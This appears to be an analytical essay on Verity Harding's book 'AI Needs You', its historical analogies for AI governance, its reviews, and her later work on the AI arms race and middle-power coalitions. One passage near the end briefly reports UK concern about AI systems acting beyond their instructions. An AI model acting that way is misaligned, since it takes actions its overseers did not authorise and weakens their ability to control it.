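In *AI Needs You*, published in March 2024, Harding argues that citizens and politicians, not only companies, should decide what AI is for. Her evidence that they can is that governments have steered powerful technologies before. She has since studied rivalry between states as director of a research project at Cambridge. She also runs a consultancy and sat on a board that advised the UK government on digital policy.

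### The argument and its origins

Harding began the research while working for DeepMind. In 2019 she held a workshop on what the AI industry could learn from earlier public policy with the economist Diane Coyle, who was also a Fellow of DeepMind's ethics unit. In *Lessons from history* (Harding, 2020), she announced a year of research at Cambridge, two years before her secondment there. Quartz's *How to regulate AI according to the 1967 Outer Space Treaty* described her as both a DeepMind researcher and a Cambridge fellow.

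Her publisher, Princeton University Press, sums up the book's message in four principles, which match its four historical chapters:

- The space race: AI should be peaceful in its intent.
- IVF: AI should embrace limitations.
- The early internet: AI should serve purpose, not profit.
- The internet after the attacks of 11 September 2001: AI should rest on the trust of society.

The 2020 plan also included Europe's ban on genetically modified crops, which did not get a chapter. It would have been a useful contrast, because governments restricted a technology that companies were keen to sell. Harding regards three of the four cases she kept as largely successful. They can show that good governance is possible, but not how often it happens. A Goodreads reviewer of *AI Needs You* made a similar complaint, asking for examples of policies that governments had botched.

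### The Outer Space Treaty

The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bans nuclear weapons from orbit, the moon and the planets, and calls space exploration "the province of all mankind". Harding credits Presidents Eisenhower, Kennedy and Johnson with balancing national defence against cooperation. She concludes that rivals can agree on limits at a very tense time, without foreseeing every problem. In her 2020 post she conceded that the treaty could not deal with private satellite companies or space debris, but she considered its modest scope a strength because it gave countries a foundation to build on.

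She pairs the treaty with lethal autonomous weapons, which can choose and attack targets without a human decision. Ruth Aylett, reviewing the book in the Morning Star, thought the 1960s were easier in one respect because only two fairly stable powers could reach space. Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, wrote in *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026) that Harding exaggerated when she called AI "a blank sheet for global norms". He has a point, since there was hardly any private business in space in 1967, whereas companies and armies were already using AI by 2024.

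Checking compliance would also be harder. Putting a warhead in orbit requires a rocket launch that other states can track, but a software change could remove a drone's need for human permission to fire.

The astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) argue in *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us* that the institutions set up to govern space in the Cold War no longer work as intended. If they are right, the treaty is still a diplomatic achievement of 1967, but it is a less reassuring model for governing AI, which private companies lead.

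### IVF and the 14-day limit

Doctors in England delivered the first IVF baby, Louise Brown, in 1978. Four years later the government asked a committee led by the philosopher Mary Warnock to consider the ethics of fertility treatment and embryo research. The committee reported in 1984, and in 1990 Parliament passed a law that required researchers to have a licence and banned experiments on embryos more than 14 days after fertilisation.

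Harding finds IVF the closest parallel to AI, because people had similar fears about corporate influence and about what it means to be human. She concludes that firm limits, reached by patiently building public consensus, can help a science develop. As Aylett notes, the rules took IVF out of party politics in Britain, while Americans are still fighting over it.

The 14-day rule is appealing partly because a limit counted in days is easy for anyone to understand. AI has no obvious equivalent. Chesterman adds that fertility treatment had an unusually clear goal, to help infertile people have a child, which made it easier to say what went too far. A general-purpose AI model has no such single goal.

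The rule also restricted researchers little at first. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Systems* (2026), a peer who recommended the Warnock report as a model for AI said that embryos at the time of the report survived in the laboratory for only a couple of days. If so, the committee set the limit well beyond what anyone could then do. This is probably the most useful part of the comparison, since people accept a limit more easily before anyone stands to gain from crossing it. The timetable is less encouraging, because the law came 12 years after Brown's birth. At that pace, a law prompted by the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 would arrive in 2034.

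### The internet before and after 2001

Harding's third case centres on ICANN, the non-profit that has coordinated internet domain names since 1998. The Clinton administration wanted a framework for the early internet, and Al Gore had promoted the network since his time in the Senate. Engineers, companies and governments worked out the rules together, in what Harding calls "unglamorous efforts by normal people in meeting rooms". ICANN later became independent of the US government. According to Aylett, Harding hopes for a similarly independent international body for AI.

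Aylett objects that ICANN regulates internet addresses and not what people do online, which is a much harder problem. Everyone on the internet also needs the same system of addresses, and so gains from having one body run it, whereas two countries can build AI under quite different rules and both systems will still work. Chesterman also points out that the openness Harding admires helped companies build tools that watch people and sell their attention.

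The last case is a warning drawn from the years after the 2001 attacks. In 2013, Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, revealed how far democracies had taken online surveillance. The public was also learning how much personal data companies collected for profit. Harding concludes that companies are building AI in "an environment of shattered trust".

Good Reading's *AI Needs You* (2024) describes some of Harding's present-day examples. In 2022, a New York concert venue turned a woman away after facial recognition identified her as a lawyer in a case against the venue's owner. Some schools use cameras to look for bored or distracted pupils.

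This comparison is the strongest because the two cases are nearly the same. AI makes it cheaper to analyse the kinds of data that governments and companies were already collecting. Harding also knew the subject first-hand from her Home Office brief, and she joined Google the month after the first Snowden reports.

### What Harding asks for, and what she says about the industry

Harding encourages readers to write to their elected representatives, speak to school officials and join a union, according to Mike Scialom's review on Nordot. Aylett's complaint that the book doesn't mention the labour movement therefore seems too strong. Harding mostly asks governments to forbid certain uses of AI. She thinks they could make quick progress by cracking down on AI-enabled surveillance, and she wants limits on autonomous weapons. She also wants the United States to lead on AI as it did on space.

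"Trust is waning. Greed is winning," Harding writes of Silicon Valley, and she says from experience that humility and willingness to compromise are scarce in the industry. The criticism that reviewers quote is about the industry's culture rather than particular decisions at DeepMind or Google. The row over patient records in Streams would have been an obvious test of her thesis, but Chesterman, Aylett and Scialom do not mention it in their discussions of the book.

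Harding sides with neither those who predict that AI will wipe out humanity nor the optimistic companies. She rejects the comparison between AI and the atomic bomb. In the BCG Henderson Institute podcast *AI Needs You with Verity Harding*, she argued that talk of an arms race helps to create one, and that in an arms race "anything goes in pursuit of winning".

That is a good reason to be careful with the metaphor, but it doesn't show that the extreme risks are small. Nuclear arms control is also not such a poor precedent for her purposes, since the Outer Space Treaty is itself partly a nuclear arms control agreement. Chesterman suggests that limits on weapons of mass destruction would have been a better example than the ones she chose, because those weapons have mostly gone unused and remained in the hands of states.

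### The reviews

Most reviewers liked the history but disagreed about its relevance to AI. Jason Furman, an economist who chaired President Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, thought Harding brought new ideas to a debate already going stale. In his Goodreads review, he noted that she was committed to a process with roles for government, business and the public rather than to any specific policy.

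Scialom saw this as the book's main fault. He wrote that history takes up most of it and that Harding makes no meaningful suggestions about how governments could oversee AI. He also faulted it for not discussing taxes on AI companies, help for people who lose their jobs, or the electricity that AI uses. Several Goodreads readers agreed, and one called AI "an afterthought" that appeared mainly in the introduction and conclusion. Library Journal reviewed *AI Needs You* more favourably, but warned librarians that the book does not explain how AI works.

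Scialom's complaint about proportions is fair. Harding (2024) gave four of the six chapters in *AI Needs You* to history. She needed some of it to show that governments can control a powerful technology, but readers who already believed that got little help with what governments should do now. Harding wants new rules because AI-enabled surveillance is legal in most places, so Scialom's objection that this legality clashes with her call for a quick crackdown on surveillance is weaker.

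Chesterman found the book most persuasive in arguing that society cannot leave the future to innovators alone. He also noticed that, for a book addressed to "you", it gives leaders a lot of credit: three presidents for the space treaty, Warnock and Margaret Thatcher for IVF, and Gore for the internet. Harding had named leadership as her first conclusion in 2020.

Her history is therefore much stronger evidence that governments can steer technology than that ordinary citizens can. The citizens' jury that DeepMind funded in 2018 came closer to the participation she recommends than most of what happened in her three success stories.

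Others doubted whether the political will exists. Sue Halpern, in the New York Review of Books, found the book very readable but wrote that the United States lacked a functional government that might regulate AI. Irish Tech News's reviewer praised Harding's analysis but ended up "a little depressed", given how poorly humanity had responded to global warming.

Princeton University Press also published endorsements of the book from Clegg, by then president of global affairs at Facebook's parent company, Meta, and his colleague Phil Reilly. Clegg called it a must-read and agreed that companies and governments can develop revolutionary technologies responsibly. His praise is weak evidence of the book's quality, because he was Harding's former boss and worked for a company that governments might regulate. But it does suggest that her proposals posed little threat to a large AI company, which fits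 Scialom's complaint.

### The AI and Geopolitics Project

Harding directs the AI and Geopolitics Project at Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy. According to the school's *AI & Geopolitics Project (AIxGEO)*, the project aims to question the idea that AI is a zero-sum arms race between the United States and China, and to move policy towards cooperation. It does this through research, meetings and work with the press.

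In an interview for Cambridge University's *What are the geopolitical implications of AI?* (2023), she said a UN treaty on AI was unlikely. She wanted governments to make better use of existing institutions, such as the OECD, instead of creating many new ones. They could still cooperate on climate science, for example, or reject the worst uses of AI together. These proposals are more modest than her enthusiasm for the Outer Space Treaty might suggest.

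For the project's December 2024 report, Harding, Coyle and their colleague Aleksei Turobov analysed hundreds of policy frameworks and agreements from international organisations to find where cooperation could start. They found early alignment on agriculture, cybersecurity, the environment, education and healthcare (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2024). The list is useful, but similar wording in policy documents doesn't show that governments would give anything up to cooperate. The rivalry between Washington and Beijing is also probably less intense in these fields, apart from cybersecurity.

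In June 2026 the project published an anthology, *Reimagining the AI Arms Race*, by Harding, Turobov and colleagues. Its contributors include the former Japanese foreign minister Taro Kono, the historian Lawrence Freedman and the two special envoys for the 2025 Paris AI summit. A meeting at Jesus College, Cambridge, that January was based on an abridged version.

Harding accepts in her essay that countries will compete over AI, but she objects to the belief that one of them can win. She argues that leaders who think they are racing to a finish line will refuse to slow down or help anyone else, even though nobody knows where the line is. Computer Weekly's *Martha Lane Fox and other experts see AI arms race as damaging* reports that she prefers the space race as an analogy, because diplomacy turned that dangerous rivalry into a system of rules.

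According to the Bennett School of Public Policy's *Reimagining the AI Arms Race* (2026), Freedman shows in his essay that domestic pressures can lock states into such competitions as much as real strategic need does. If he is right, a better metaphor may not change much, because those pressures would remain.

### Harding's views in 2026

In *This Former DeepMind Exec Thinks the AI Arms Race Could End in Disaster* (Khalili, 2026), Harding told WIRED that the arms race idea came from two groups. One sincerely believed that AI was dangerous and that democracies should therefore control it. The other opposed regulation and found it convenient to warn that rules would let China win.

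She also called the major AI labs complicit. She said that describing AI as an arms race gives them power because it implies that only they have the answer. This criticism is blunter than the passages reviewers quoted from her book, and it applies to her former employer's industry.

Her main proposal is a coalition of middle powers, such as Canada, France, Japan, South Korea, India and the UK. She supports building national capacity in Britain and Europe but considers it unrealistic for every country to develop all of its own AI technology. In a coalition, India could contribute its scale, Britain its researchers and start-ups, and Canada its critical minerals. The members would have more leverage over the United States and China than any would have alone. It is less clear what they would ask for, or what would keep them together if the United States offered one of them better terms.

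She is wary of leaving companies in charge of regulation, but also of where governments are heading. She sees the Trump administration's attempt to impose export controls on American AI models as a symptom of the arms race mentality. If that mentality continues, she expects excessive government control, less safe systems and "vassal states" that have to pick a superpower.

British policy in late 2026 is more concerned with AI systems that act beyond their instructions. In *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, Narayan (2026) announced plans for responding to such incidents and said that the government's AI Security Institute was testing new models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. The minister added that Britain had been working with the labs and the US government to keep its access to models before release. Harding's coalition might reduce this kind of dependence on them.

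### Formation Advisory and the Digital Advisory Board

Harding founded Formation Advisory. Her University of Cambridge biography says she advises "the world's leading CEOs and public figures" on AI strategy through it, but does not name any of them.

She also sat on the Digital Advisory Board, which advised the Cabinet Office's Central Digital and Data Office and the Government Digital Service on technology in government. The Minister for the Cabinet Office appointed its members. The board closed in July 2024, after the general election.

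Each role makes her more useful in the others, which could also create conflicts of interest. A company that sells software to government would value a consultant who knew what officials were planning. An AI company might hope that becoming her client would soften her public criticism of the labs. A researcher who depends on chief executives for income might avoid certain subjects without being asked. No public evidence suggests that any of this happened, and her remarks to WIRED about the labs do not suggest that she was protecting them.

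The *Digital Advisory Board* page on GOV.UK lists Harding's decade at Alphabet, her consultancy and her Cambridge fellowship. It also lists her time as Google's interim head of public policy for the UK and Ireland. The government thus disclosed that an adviser on its technology had once represented a large technology company in dealings with it.

Harding's entry names only her own firm and does not show who was paying it. Another member, Matthew Timms, disclosed on the same page that he advised Thales, a defence and technology company, so a reader could judge whether that mattered. The Cabinet Office may have asked Harding privately for a fuller declaration. The business appointment rules would not have required one, since her obligations under them had ended long before.
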